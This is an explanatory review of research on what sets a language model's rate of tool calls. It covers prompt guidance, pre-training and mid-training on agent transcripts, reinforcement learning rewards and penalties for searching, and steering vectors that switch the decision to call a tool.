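OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* similarly advises developers not to carry over every instruction from old prompts, because earlier models needed more detailed directions. It recommends reserving words such as "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for rules that have no exceptions. For decisions such as when to search, it prefers rules that state the conditions.

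Its example is a "retrieval budget", which tells the model to start with one broad search for an ordinary question. The model should search again only in certain cases, such as when a required fact is missing or the user asked for a complete list, and never just to improve the wording of an answer. Despite the name, this budget is only a written instruction, unlike the `max_tool_calls` setting. It is much more specific than a request to use tools sparingly, but Sun and colleagues didn't test rules this detailed.

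Anthropic now sometimes writes different instructions for different models. For example, it publishes several versions of an instruction for Claude to search for the product's label before stating a dose of a children's medicine. Developers should copy the version for their model word for word. A company that upgrades its model without changing its prompt may therefore see a new search habit, even though the prompt caused no trouble with the previous model.

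## What pre-training contributes

When neither the code nor the prompt fully explains a search habit, part of the cause must be in the weights. Pre-training could contribute the ability to write a tool call that the surrounding software can read, a tendency to call tools instead of answering directly, or knowledge that makes particular searches relevant. For example, a model that has learned that singers often sell perfumes has grounds to look up the singer behind one, and Grok 4 would have had little basis for looking up Elon Musk's views without some information about who owned the company that made it. A model could have the ability and the knowledge but still almost never search.

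### Writing a tool call

Some base models can barely write a tool call. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models requests from a standard tool-calling benchmark, with an average of about four tools to choose from. Base versions of Google's Gemma 3 and of Llama 3.1 wrote the right tool name for only 2 to 10 per cent of requests, while post-trained versions did so for 90 to 95 per cent. Picking a listed tool at random would be right about 29 per cent of the time, so on most requests the base models probably failed to name any of the listed tools.

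The base models might have struggled only with the format, so the researchers wrote the opening of the call themselves and left the model to fill in the tool's name. This did not help the two Gemma base models they tested, but the base version of Qwen3-4B named the right tool on 80 per cent of requests, up from 58 per cent. Qwen's pre-training data may have contained more text of this kind, but Wu and colleagues did not test that, and they leave open which stage of training builds tool use.

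This experiment measured which tool a model names when a call is expected, not how readily a base model calls a tool when it could answer without one.

### Reinforcement learning from base models

Early work taught models to use tools by training them on examples. Toolformer (Schick et al., 2023) used supervised fine-tuning to improve a model's use of search. By 2025, several groups were skipping the examples and applying reinforcement learning directly to base models, which makes it easier to see what pre-training alone had contributed.

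In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained base and instruction-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The instruction-tuned versions had already had general post-training as assistants. The models answered factual questions, some of which required several facts, and could search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct, so searching was not rewarded by itself.

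For about the first 100 steps of training, the 7-billion-parameter base model mostly learned to drop filler words, and its responses became shorter. They then grew longer as it searched more, and its reward rose substantially. Jin and colleagues report that the number of valid searches increased during training. The instruction-tuned models began with higher rewards and improved faster, but the base models ended with similar rewards.

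Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) saw much the same thing in *ZEROSEARCH* without using a real search engine in training. A second language model, fine-tuned to imitate Google, wrote the search results, and the researchers made these results less reliable as training went on. Instruction-tuned models started ahead because they were better at following the instructions for searching, but the base models caught up. The smallest Qwen base model correctly answered an average of 8.8 per cent of questions across seven test sets before reinforcement learning and 34.5 per cent afterwards.

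The table gives the average share of correct answers on the seven test sets after training. The two experiments used different search engines for testing, so scores can't be compared between them.

| Experiment | Model | Started from base | Started from instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 30.3% | 32.5% |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 43.1% | 38.5% |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | 47.9% | 43.3% |
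| Sun, Qiao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 34.5% | 31.7% |
| Sun, Qiao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 40.9% | 39.1% |
| Sun, Qiao and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 36.1% | 31.0% |

The base models scored higher in five of the six comparisons, but I wouldn't conclude much from that lead, because it depends on the training method. When Jin and colleagues trained the 7B models with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, the instruction-tuned version scored 39.6 per cent and the base version 35.0 per cent.

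A model may make many tool calls early in training because it does not yet know how to use the tool. In the Llama run, the number of exchanges with the search engine fell sharply before it rose. Sun, Qiao and colleagues attribute the early excess to redundant attempts by a model that did not yet know how to call the search engine properly. *Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) also reports that, when base models could run code to solve maths problems, the share of responses with code dipped and then rose significantly.

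Frequent, useful searching therefore appeared during reinforcement learning, although pre-training had left something to build on. It need not have left much. As Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out, reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if a base model never produces a successful attempt. But rare successes can be enough. If a base model makes a useful search with probability *p*, the chance of at least one in *n* attempts is

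1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 0.1 per cent and each training step has 512 attempts, the chance of at least one useful search is 40 per cent in the first step and 99 per cent within ten steps. A habit that is very rare in the base model could therefore become common after training.

### What the training prompt and the Qwen models complicate

Both search experiments used essentially the same prompt. It gave the markers to put around a query, said the model could search if it lacked some knowledge, and added that it could "search as many times as you want". Jin and colleagues avoided requiring searches so that they could observe what the model learned. But the prompt still supplied both the format of a call and a reason to make one, so the results can't show how often a base model would search if a tool were merely available.

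The Qwen2.5 base models are also unusual. When Liu and colleagues gave several base models 500 maths questions with no chat template, the Qwen2.5 models answered every time, whereas an ordinary base model often just continues the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher on five maths tests without a template (38.2 per cent) than with Qwen's own (26.5 per cent). Liu and colleagues suspect that its pre-training data included questions joined to their answers, which would make it resemble a fine-tuned model from the start. The Llama result is some evidence that the rise in searching isn't peculiar to Qwen.

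One transcript from Search-R1 shows how hard it can be to tell which stage of training produced a habit. The question was where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. A model trained without search guessed Beyoncé and answered Houston. The model trained with search looked up the perfume, found Britney Spears, and learned that she was born in McComb, Mississippi. It then searched for McComb's location, although it already had the answer. Jin and colleagues interpret this last search as self-verification. Neither the prompt nor the reward required it, but the model might have learned to check its answers in either pre-training or reinforcement learning.

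### Agent transcripts late in pre-training

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training, in which a base model continues learning to predict the next token on more carefully chosen data, often including transcripts of AI agents using tools. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA did this for its Nemotron models. Transcripts made up 10 per cent of the mid-training text. They came from a collection of over a million transcripts, which contained 30 million tool calls. NVIDIA filtered out malformed calls and loops in which an agent kept inspecting the same files. If the loops had stayed in, the base model might have learned to repeat them.

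To measure the effect of the transcripts, the researchers mid-trained two copies of a base model on 100 billion tokens each, one with the transcripts and one without, then fine-tuned both identically. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the copy with transcripts scored 63.5 per cent and the other scored 60.5. A model with no mid-training scored 59.7.

The training of Alibaba's AgentFounder comes closer to teaching a model whether to search. In *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen3 base model on about 300 billion more tokens of agent data and general knowledge. To produce some of this data, a language model read a question, then wrote an analysis and a first step, either a tool call or a direct answer. The extra training raised scores on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, by 4.5, 11.3 or 14.3 percentage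 points, depending on which of three datasets was used for fine-tuning afterward. *Let It Flow* (2025) states that its additional pre-training was meant to teach skills such as "recognizing when to use tools".

These gains are in task scores, which can rise without any change in how often a model calls tools, because it writes better queries or makes better use of the results. But they do show that training done before post-training can still affect performance afterward.

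Mid-training also makes it harder to say where pre-training ends. NVIDIA put its transcripts in a chat template and trained the model only on the agent's side of them, much as in supervised fine-tuning. AgentFounder's data included transcripts that Alibaba had discarded from earlier post-training. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that its developers added transcripts from their own reinforcement learning runs to pre-training. If reinforcement learning taught one model to check every date, its transcripts could pass the habit to the next base model before that model had any post-training.

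Habits could also pass between companies. *SynthTools* (2025) trained Qwen3 base models on tool-use transcripts from GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model. A search habit in the resulting model might have begun in OpenAI's post-training, even though the Qwen model learned it by predicting text.

### Assistant transcripts on the web

A developer who adds no transcripts may still include some by accident, because people post their conversations with chatbots online. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that one can't rule out that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on other models' output. It compares OpenAI's older davinci-002 to steel made before nuclear testing, which lacks the contamination found in later steel.

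Such transcripts could teach a base model that assistants look things up, but older text could teach something similar. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with the assistant character in two post-trained models. When they strengthened the same pattern in the base versions, those models tended to write as helpful kinds of people. The researchers conclude that the character mainly builds on human roles already present in the base model, and that post-training adds associations such as being an AI. They did not test tool use, so it is unknown whether a readiness to look things up comes with those roles.

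Finding assistant transcripts in a model's pre-training data doesn't prove that they caused a habit. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) studied where models' statements about their own consciousness come from. One of the two model families, OLMo 2, had assistant transcripts in its pre-training data, but the standard denial of being conscious was almost absent from that data and common in the much smaller set of fine-tuning examples.

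### How to test for a pre-training origin

Šekrst's method would also work for studying search habits. She ran the same 40 test items on 66 pre-training checkpoints and three later stages of OLMo 2, and counted relevant phrases in the training data. A researcher studying tool use could measure how often the model calls tools at each checkpoint, and count tool calls and phrases such as "let me look that up" in each dataset.

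If the habit already appears in the base model under a neutral prompt, that would be evidence that it came from pre-training. The prompt would have to show how to call a tool without recommending it, unlike the one in the search experiments. The researcher should count failed attempts as well as valid calls, because a base model may try to search and get the format wrong. A difference between a base model and an assistant may also partly reflect the assistant's chat template, since Šekrst found that post-trained models largely went back to base-model behaviour when she removed theirs.

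Stronger evidence would come from removing the suspected data and training again. Let *D* be the full pre-training data, *D*′ the same data with the tool transcripts replaced by other text, and *W*(*D*) the weights after pre-training on *D* and a fixed course of post-training. The contribution of the transcripts to the call rate is then

*r*(*C*, *S*, *W*(*D*)) − *r*(*C*, *S*, *W*(*D*′)).

In NVIDIA's comparison, Singhal and colleagues used this design but measured task scores instead of the call rate. They found that tests on base models did not reliably predict results after fine-tuning, so the models need post-training before the final measurement. A tendency from pre-training might stay hidden until fine-tuning teaches the model to write a valid call.

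Outsiders can rarely run either test on a deployed assistant, because companies usually keep its base model and training data private. Šekrst says nobody can trace frontier models in this way because they lack access to these stages. For open models such as Qwen3, anyone can test the released base version, but repeating the training without certain data requires access to the training data. The developer has both the base model and the data, and can reduce the computation needed by repeating only mid-training and later stages if the suspected transcripts were added in mid-training.

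## How fine-tuning and reinforcement learning set the rate of tool calls

Even if pre-training leaves a model with only a weak tendency to call tools, post-training can turn that tendency into a habit. Reinforcement learning can triple a model's tool calls or nearly eliminate them, without anyone writing a rule about when to call a tool.

### Copying another model's searches

Researchers often fine-tune a model on examples from a stronger model, and it can pick up the stronger model's search habits. In *Pangu DeepDiver*, Shi, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Huawei's Pangu, to answer questions by searching the live web. They fine-tuned each model on about 5,500 examples with responses from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, and then applied reinforcement learning.

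The table gives the average number of search rounds per question and the share of correct answers. One round can contain up to five queries.

| Model and questions | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu, web puzzles | 3.80 rounds, 20.4% | 1.84 rounds, 30.3% | 2.89 rounds, 38.1% |
| Pangu, simple facts | 1.87 rounds, 61.7% | 1.37 rounds, 78.1% | 2.61 rounds, 83.7% |
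| Qwen2.5, web puzzles | 2.24 rounds, 17.0% | 1.85 rounds, 27.9% | 2.51 rounds, 37.6% |
| Qwen2.5, simple facts | 1.96 rounds, 65.3% | 1.35 rounds, 75.5% | 1.90 rounds, 81.9% |

Fine-tuning, which was meant to teach the models to search, reduced the number of rounds in every row. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1.48 rounds on the puzzles and 1.17 on the simple questions, so both models had moved closer to their teacher. DeepSeek-R1 could use few rounds because it had already learned many of the answers, but the smaller models copied its short searches without having its knowledge. On one puzzle, a version of Qwen2.5 trained only on DeepSeek-R1's responses suggested the racing driver Nico Hülkenberg in its first round and never corrected the mistake.

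Reinforcement learning then raised the number of rounds again, but on the puzzles Pangu still searched less than it had before any of this training. A comparison that began after fine-tuning would not show this decrease.

### How a reward for correct answers changes tool use

Most of the experiments in this section use a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, or a close variant. The model attempts the same question several times, and the training software compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Training then makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

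Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question, four with a search and four without. Three of the four attempts with a search are correct, as are two of the four without. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.625. The attempts with a search average 0.75 and the others 0.5, so on balance training makes searching more likely, even though the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct.

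Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, express this as a condition. Let *P*(tool) be the probability of a correct answer with a tool call and *P*(memory) the probability without one. *R* is the reward for a correct answer, Δ*C* is the extra cost of the call, and λ is the weight that the reward gives to cost. A call pays when

*P*(tool) − *P*(memory) > (λ/*R*) Δ*C*.

If the reward doesn't penalise tool calls, λ is 0 and so is the right-hand side. Any gain in accuracy then favours a call, even one extra correct answer in 10,000. Calling this often is the best strategy under the reward, though a user might consider it overuse. If calls make a model less accurate, a reward for correct answers favours avoiding them even without a penalty.

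The condition describes the best possible strategy, which a real training run may not reach. Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. Each model went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. During reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 turns with a tool call per problem on the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

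Some of the extra calls may have been useful. The researchers estimated an upper limit on reasonable tool use from 1,024 attempts at each problem by the models before reinforcement learning, and the trained models consistently exceeded it. But the earlier models might have been unable to solve problems that need longer calculations.

They then continued training with a new reward that subtracted 0.05 per call from the score for a correct answer. In the final evaluation, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 1.7 turns, compared with 5.1 under the original reward, and its average accuracy fell by only 1.1 percentage points. On grade-school problems, calls fell from 2.2 to 0.3 per problem and accuracy stayed at 92 per cent. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 40.0 to 35.8 per cent, a drop of little more than one problem on a 30-problem test.

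The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The new training also sampled 32 attempts per problem instead of the standard 16, so the penalty was not the only change. A separate test of group size and temperature in the same paper found 4.7 calls per problem with 32 attempts, and the paper does not explain why this differs from the 1.7.

The experiment also used Python rather than web search. A search engine can supply a fact the model never learned, while Python often performs a calculation the model could have done itself. The experiment supports the general mechanism, but it isn't evidence for any particular rate of searching.

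### Why easy questions don't correct the habit

When only correctness is rewarded, a model usually can't learn from easy questions that it can manage without tools. If all eight attempts at an easy question are correct, they all earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the ones without a call. The GRPO variant that Zeng and colleagues used discards such groups altogether. A habit of calling tools that earns reward on hard questions could therefore spread to easy ones, because training doesn't discourage it there.

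Not every model trained with reinforcement learning for tool use calls tools more often than ordinary models do. Zeng and colleagues report that four models trained this way made about 65 per cent more calls on easy problems than six ordinary open models. But nearly all of the gap comes from one model, ReTool-32B, which made 3.09 calls per problem. The other three averaged 0.87, close to the ordinary models' 0.86.

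Further training can also undo the habit. The researchers collected pairs of correct solutions to the same problem, one with about one call at most and one with many, and trained models to prefer the one with fewer calls. This method, direct preference optimisation, does not require the model to generate new attempts during training. It cut ReTool-32B's turns by 83 per cent and raised its accuracy by about 3 points, but it cut Qwen3-8B's turns by only 23 per cent.

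### One reward, three call rates

The rate of tool calls depends on both the reward for correct answers and what the model could do when reinforcement learning began. In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which can read images, and gave it two tools, one for enlarging part of an image and one for running Python code.

The researchers made three sets of 2,000 fine-tuning examples, each with 1,500 examples of tool use and the same 500 direct answers. Each tool-use example had exactly one call in the first set, two or three in the second, and at least four in the third. The sets had similar total lengths. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set, then gave all three copies the same reinforcement learning, using the same 16,384 questions in the same order and rewarding only the final answer. They tested the models on 6,431 questions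 about charts, diagrams and other images.

| Calls in fine-tuning examples | Call rate before RL | Call rate after RL | Accuracy after RL, tools available | Accuracy after RL, tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 67.7% | 75.0% | 67.7% | 67.7% |
| Two or three | 58.5% | 20.8% | 67.7% | 70.6% |
| Four or more | 50.6% | 5.4% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

The three finished models were about equally accurate, but one called a tool on three-quarters of requests and another on about one in twenty. All three used the same software and the same prompt, which told them to use tools only when "genuinely helpful", so the difference must come from the weights. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have little reason to suspect the difference in tool use.

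The examples with the most calls produced the lowest call rate, but they had a lasting effect on how many calls the model made when it did use a tool. In those cases, the third model made an average of 6.3 calls, compared with 1.3 for the first model. Averaged over all requests, the third model made roughly 0.3 calls per request and the first made roughly 1.0.

Hu and colleagues don't report repeat runs for the first two sets, so chance may explain part of the difference. They did repeat the third, and accuracy on it varied by about one percentage point between runs, nearly as much as it differed between the models. Chance is much less likely to explain the 70-point gap in call rate.

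### An equation for the call rate

To explain the divergence, Hu and colleagues derive an equation for how the call rate changes during training. For a single question, let *I* be the probability that an attempt includes at least one tool call. *C* is the accuracy of attempts with a call, *D* is the accuracy of attempts without one, and *t* is training time. Then

d*I*/d*t* = *I*(1 − *I*)(*C* − *D*).

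The derivation assumes that each possible attempt's probability *p* changes at the rate (*r* − *A*)*p*, where *r* is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and *A* is the average accuracy. Summing over all attempts with a call gives d*I*/d*t* = *I*(*C* − *A*). Substituting *A* = *IC* + (1 − *I*)*D* then gives the equation.

Suppose the model calls a tool on half of its attempts, and is right 60 per cent of the time with a call and 70 per cent without. Then *I* = 0.5, *C* = 0.6 and *D* = 0.7, so

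d*I*/d*t* = 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.7) = −0.025.

The call rate is falling by 2.5 percentage points per unit of training time. The unit is arbitrary, so the direction of the change matters more than its size. Swapping the values of *C* and *D* would make the rate rise just as fast. The rate changes slowly when *I* is close to 0 or 1, because nearly all the attempts are then of one kind, with few of the other kind to compare them with.

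This fits the two models whose call rates fell. Just after fine-tuning, the model trained on four or more calls was right on 43.5 per cent of questions with tools available and 63.5 per cent without them. It had learned to make many calls without benefiting from them, so reinforcement learning favoured direct answers. The one-call model fits less clearly, because its call rate rose even though access to tools made almost no difference to its accuracy before or after reinforcement learning. Tools may have helped on some of its training questions, but the pooled test scores can't show this.

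*C* and *D* have to come from attempts at the same question. If a model calls tools mainly on hard questions, its accuracy with calls could be lower than its accuracy without them even though every call helps. To predict the direction of training, a developer would need many attempts at each training question, both with and without calls.

The equation also simplifies training by treating each question separately, assuming that training follows the expected reward exactly, and omitting the part of GRPO that discourages large departures from the starting model. In real training, the model uses the same weights for every question, so learning to avoid calls on one question can affect its calls on another.

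A rough calculation suggests that these omissions matter, and that the equation predicts the direction of change better than its size. In the equation, all correct attempts grow at the same relative rate, so the odds of a call can change in the long run only by a factor of *C*/*D*, using the values at the start. In the example above, the call rate would eventually fall from 50 per cent to 46 per cent. For the model trained on four or more calls, the test scores imply a ratio of about 0.38, if its direct answers were about as accurate as its answers with tools removed. That ratio would reduce its call rate from 51 per cent to about 28 per cent, but the actual rate fell to 5 per cent.

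### What the examples taught, and when training stopped

Hu and colleagues suspect that the decisive difference between the three sets was the amount of reasoning before each call. Because the sets had similar total lengths, examples with more calls had less room to explain each one. Reasoning before each call averaged 623 tokens in the first set and 161 in the third.

To test this, the researchers kept only 320 of the 2,000 examples in the third set, favouring those with the most reasoning per call, and repeated them to keep the amount of training about the same. After reinforcement learning, accuracy with tools rose from 66.2 to 69.8 per cent. A model trained on a random selection with a similar mix of sources, tools, lengths and numbers of calls reached 68.4 per cent, so the mix explains part of the improvement. Tools now raised the model's accuracy by 1.2 points, whereas they had lowered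 the original model's by 2.7.

In a longer run, the new model's call rate fell from 58.5 per cent to 2.9 per cent after 16 training steps, then rose to 5.2 per cent at step 32 and 19.1 per cent at step 64, so the selected examples did not simply raise the rate. The original model's rate continued to fall, reaching 0.1 per cent by step 64. The new model's accuracy was nearly the same at steps 32 and 64, at 69.8 and 69.4 per cent. A developer looking only at accuracy would have had almost no basis for choosing between those two checkpoints, even though their call rates differed nearly fourfold.

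### When the tool is a search engine

Training on search questions usually raises the rate of tool calls, because researchers tend to choose questions that a model can't answer from memory. *ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 19,938 questions that each require several facts. The reward depended on how closely the answer matched the correct one, with a small reward for a wrong answer in the right format. Searching earned no bonus or penalty, and the prompt allowed the model to search Wikipedia "if needed". The average number of searches per attempt grew throughout training in both the base and instruction-tuned models.

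One question was who won the 2018 presidential election in the country where Martín Ramírez Pech's political party operates. The model searched for his name, got results about a different Martín Ramírez, and searched again with "political party" added. It identified the country as Mexico and then searched for the 2018 Mexican election. A model of this size may well have been able to name the winner without that last search, but the reward did not penalize unnecessary searches, and searching might have prevented a mistake.

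In DeepDiver, Shi and colleagues rewarded searching more directly. When only attempts with a search solved a problem, those successful attempts earned an extra reward of 1.0. Pangu's increase from 1.84 to 2.89 rounds therefore can't be attributed to a reward for correctness alone. The researchers also designed the training puzzles to require information from outside the model.

Training that rewards only correct answers can produce a model that always searches. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSearch*, tested a released version of Search-R1, which was trained with such a reward. It searched on every question in their tests, although it could answer 27.6 per cent of them without searching. They also trained smaller models with and without a search engine. Qwen2.5-3B answered 38.1 per cent of questions correctly with search and 23.1 per cent without it. With a gain of 15 points, this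 kind of reward strongly favours searching and does nothing to discourage unnecessary searches.

### Putting a price on searches

Developers can try to restore the model's choice of whether to search by penalizing searches or changing the mix of training questions. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025) did both in *MMSearch-R1*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer questions about images with up to two searches per question, and reduced the reward for a correct answer if the model had searched.

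The researchers had an earlier version of the model attempt each training question eight times. They discarded questions that it never answered correctly, and classed a question as "search-free" if at least one correct attempt used no search. The final training set had about 3,400 questions that required a search and 1,600 that didn't.

Removing either the penalty or the data balancing made the model's search ratio rise rapidly to nearly 100 per cent. With both in place, the ratio was lower and more stable, and the model earned a slightly smaller reward. Balanced data matter because the penalty has the most effect when the model can already answer some of the questions from memory.

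The finished model's search ratio averaged 67.1 per cent over five tests. It ranged from 42.5 per cent on a test of general visual knowledge to 88.5 per cent on one built largely from recent news, so the model had learned to some extent to distinguish between kinds of question. These figures may not be call rates, because Wu and colleagues define the search ratio in one place as the share of responses with a search and in another as the share of permitted searches that the model used.

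A penalty can also remove searches that the model needs. Lin and colleagues reduced the reward for a correct answer by 0.05 for each search. Qwen2.5-3B then searched less, but its accuracy fell from 38.1 to 33.2 per cent. When it answered without searching, it was right only 36 per cent of the time. Llama-3.2-3B lost 4.5 points of accuracy under the same penalty.

Under Zeng and colleagues' condition, such a small penalty should eliminate only searches that add very little. A model that always made two searches and was right 38.1 per cent of the time would average 0.343 under the penalised reward. The trained model could average at most 0.332 on the same tests, even if none of its correct answers involved a search, so it had probably not found the best strategy for these questions. One possible reason is that the researchers balanced the difficulty of the training questions, so the model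 may have learned to rely on its memory more than the tests justified.

GRPO can also magnify a small penalty, because it usually divides each attempt's difference from the group average by the spread of rewards within the group. Suppose all eight attempts at a question are correct, and four of them used one search, with a penalty of 0.05. The rewards are 1 and 0.95, so the spread is tiny. After the division, the attempts that searched are discouraged as strongly as wrong answers would be in a group that was half right and half wrong. A penalty of 0.01 would have almost the same effect here.

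Lin and colleagues avoided the penalty by training the model separately to decide when to search. They first trained it to answer questions both with and without search. They then had it attempt each training question several times from memory, and labelled the question as answerable if at least half of the attempts succeeded. In a second stage, they rewarded the model for predicting this label. The finished system's search habit is partly learned and partly programmed, because the model first judges whether it can answer from memory, and software then gives it one of two prompts, with or without search.

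This method cut searches by 34 to 38 per cent compared with training on correct answers alone. Accuracy fell by about 2 points, a smaller drop than with the penalty. The system still makes many wrong judgements, and its search rate depends on the threshold the researchers chose for calling a question answerable. When they raised that threshold well above one half, the model searched more.

### An intended skill and an unplanned rate

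Companies train models to decide when to use tools. OpenAI has said it did this with o3 and o4-mini, and Wu and colleagues cite its similar account of Deep Research, its product for long web investigations. According to that account, OpenAI trained Deep Research with end-to-end reinforcement learning, in which the reward applies to a whole attempt, including its searches.

Statements like these are good evidence that a company intended to teach a skill, but much weaker evidence that it chose how often the model would use it. For example, in the experiment with three sets of examples, Hu and colleagues wanted all three models to use tools when they helped, but the reward didn't specify a call rate. The rates of 75, 21 and 5 per cent came from the combination of the examples, the questions, the reward and the point at which training stopped.

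Huawei's developers wanted DeepDiver to search more on harder problems, and it did, but only slightly. The Qwen2.5 version averaged 2.34 search rounds on the easier puzzles and 2.60 on the harder ones. As a side effect, DeepDiver also searched much more than other models even on simple tasks, which Shi and colleagues list as a problem for future work. A developer can therefore train a model to search without intending how often it does so.

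A low rate is equally hard to interpret from outside. Zeng and colleagues gave commercial models a Python tool and grade-school mathematics problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, both now superseded, could each solve more than 95 per cent of the problems at least half the time without the tool. On those problems, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.10 calls and DeepSeek-V3.2 0.98. OpenAI may have penalised unnecessary calls in training, or GPT-5.2 may have learned in training that calls didn't improve its answers to such problems. Either would produce a low rate, but only the first would mean that OpenAI intended it.

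## How the decision to call a tool is represented inside the model

Researchers who have a model's weights can examine how it decides to call a tool, which its call rate doesn't show. In several open models, they have found a point between the prompt and the call where they can switch the decision.

### Reading and altering internal activity

A language model processes text through a series of layers (Qwen3-8B has 36). For each token, it keeps a list of up to a few thousand numbers, and each layer adds to those numbers. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to compute a score for every possible next token.

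A probe, like the one in the When2Tool study, only reads these numbers. To test whether the numbers affect the model's output, researchers change them while the model runs and see whether the output changes. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts and copy the numbers at one layer and token from the first run into the second. In steering, they add a fixed list of numbers, called a vector or direction, to the model's own. Neither method alters the prompt or the weights.

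### Switching the decision with one verb

Gong and colleagues wanted pairs of almost identical prompts that led to different decisions. They gave Qwen3-8B coding tasks and a tool for writing files, and changed only the verb in the request. The model called the tool when asked to "write" a function but answered in text when asked to "discuss" it. The researchers kept 500 pairs in which the verb made this difference, using 300 to find the mechanism and 200 to test it.

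The researchers then copied activations from the "write" runs into the "discuss" runs, one layer and position at a time. This worked at the verb in early layers and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. At layer 24, copying the activations at that last token made the model open a tool call on all 200 test prompts.

To find what the pairs had in common, the researchers averaged the differences between them. If *h* is the list of numbers at layer 24 and the last token, the tool-call vector is

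*μ* = average of (*h*(write) − *h*(discuss)),

where "write" and "discuss" each stand for a group of five similar verbs. Adding *μ* produced a call on every "discuss" prompt in the test set, and subtracting it stopped every call on the "write" prompts. In a separate control, random vectors of the same length induced calls on 19 per cent of prompts and stopped 2 per cent, so the effect depends mainly on the direction of the change and not just its size.

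These perfect scores come from prompts selected for a clean contrast. Gong and colleagues therefore tried the vector on other tools, changing its length but not its direction. For web search, adding the vector induced a call in all 100 held-out pairs, and subtracting it stopped the call in all 100. The results were the same for database queries and emails.

The vector had less effect in long conversations. The researchers tested it on τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer service conversations, where the model had between 16 and 43 tools. Adding the vector made Qwen3-8B call a tool at 70 per cent of the points where it would otherwise have replied in text. Subtracting it stopped only 37 per cent of calls, so most calls must have depended at least partly on something other than the vector.

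Six other models from Alibaba, Mistral and IBM had similar vectors. On requests with no explicit instruction to act, subtracting the vector stopped at least 93 per cent of tool calls in every model except IBM's Granite, where it stopped 36 per cent.

All these tests measured only whether the reply opened with a tool call. Gong and colleagues did not check whether the calls were useful or correct. In a model that always reasons first, such as Claude Fable 5.1, researchers would have to look for the decision later in the reply.

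### What each part of the scaffold does

The same study removed parts of the scaffold to see which made Qwen3-8B so likely to call a tool. The table gives the average probability, across 200 coding tasks, that the reply opened with the call marker. Neutral requests used verbs such as "handle" and "process".

| Scaffold | Neutral requests | "Discuss" requests |
|---|---|---|
| Full scaffold | 0.85 | 0.004 |
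| No tool description | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Tool description replaced by neutral text of the same length | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| No template for writing a call | under 0.000001 | under 0.000001 |
| Template alone | 1.00 | 0.995 |

With the template alone, the model almost always began a call, even though the prompt described no tool it could use. This shows a readiness to write the marker and is very unlikely to reflect a judgement that a tool would help. The near-zero figures also need careful reading, because the template tells the model which marker to use and the researchers counted only replies that opened with that marker. An attempt to call a tool in another format would have counted as no call.

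Adding the tool description to the rest of the scaffold made calls less likely, especially on "discuss" requests. The description apparently helped the model recognise which requests the tool suited. In another test, the model called the tool on 4 per cent of requests with the verb "review" when the tool wrote files, and on 100 per cent when the tool submitted reviews. So the effect of "review" depends on the tool.

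Gong and colleagues conclude that the scaffold makes the model ready to call a tool whenever the user supplies a task, and that some requests then suppress this readiness. The model made no calls in response to greetings or unrelated questions, even with the full scaffold. The researchers broke down the activity in layers 20 to 23 into features, patterns that each respond to a particular kind of text. Features that were more active on "discuss" requests accounted for about twice as much of the difference between the two kinds of request as features that were more active on "write" requests. When the researchers disabled five features that made a call less likely, the call rate on "discuss" requests rose from 3 to 25.5 per cent. When they disabled five random features instead, the rate was 2.5 per cent.

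This is good evidence of suppression, but encouragement may matter almost as much. In a separate set of 300 tasks, the average probability of a call was 0.855 for neutral requests, 0.008 for "discuss" requests and 0.9993 for "write" requests. A probability of 0.855 has little room to rise, so odds give a fairer comparison. "Discuss" verbs divided the odds of a call by roughly 730, and "write" verbs multiplied them by roughly 240. These figures are approximate because they were calculated from average probabilities.

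### Turning the call rate up and down

Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, found a direction by comparing ordinary questions rather than pairs of verbs. They ranked a few thousand questions by how likely the model was to begin its reply with a tool call, then subtracted the model's average activity for the lowest-ranked questions from its average for the highest-ranked. They did this for five open models that had a search engine, a calculator and Python.

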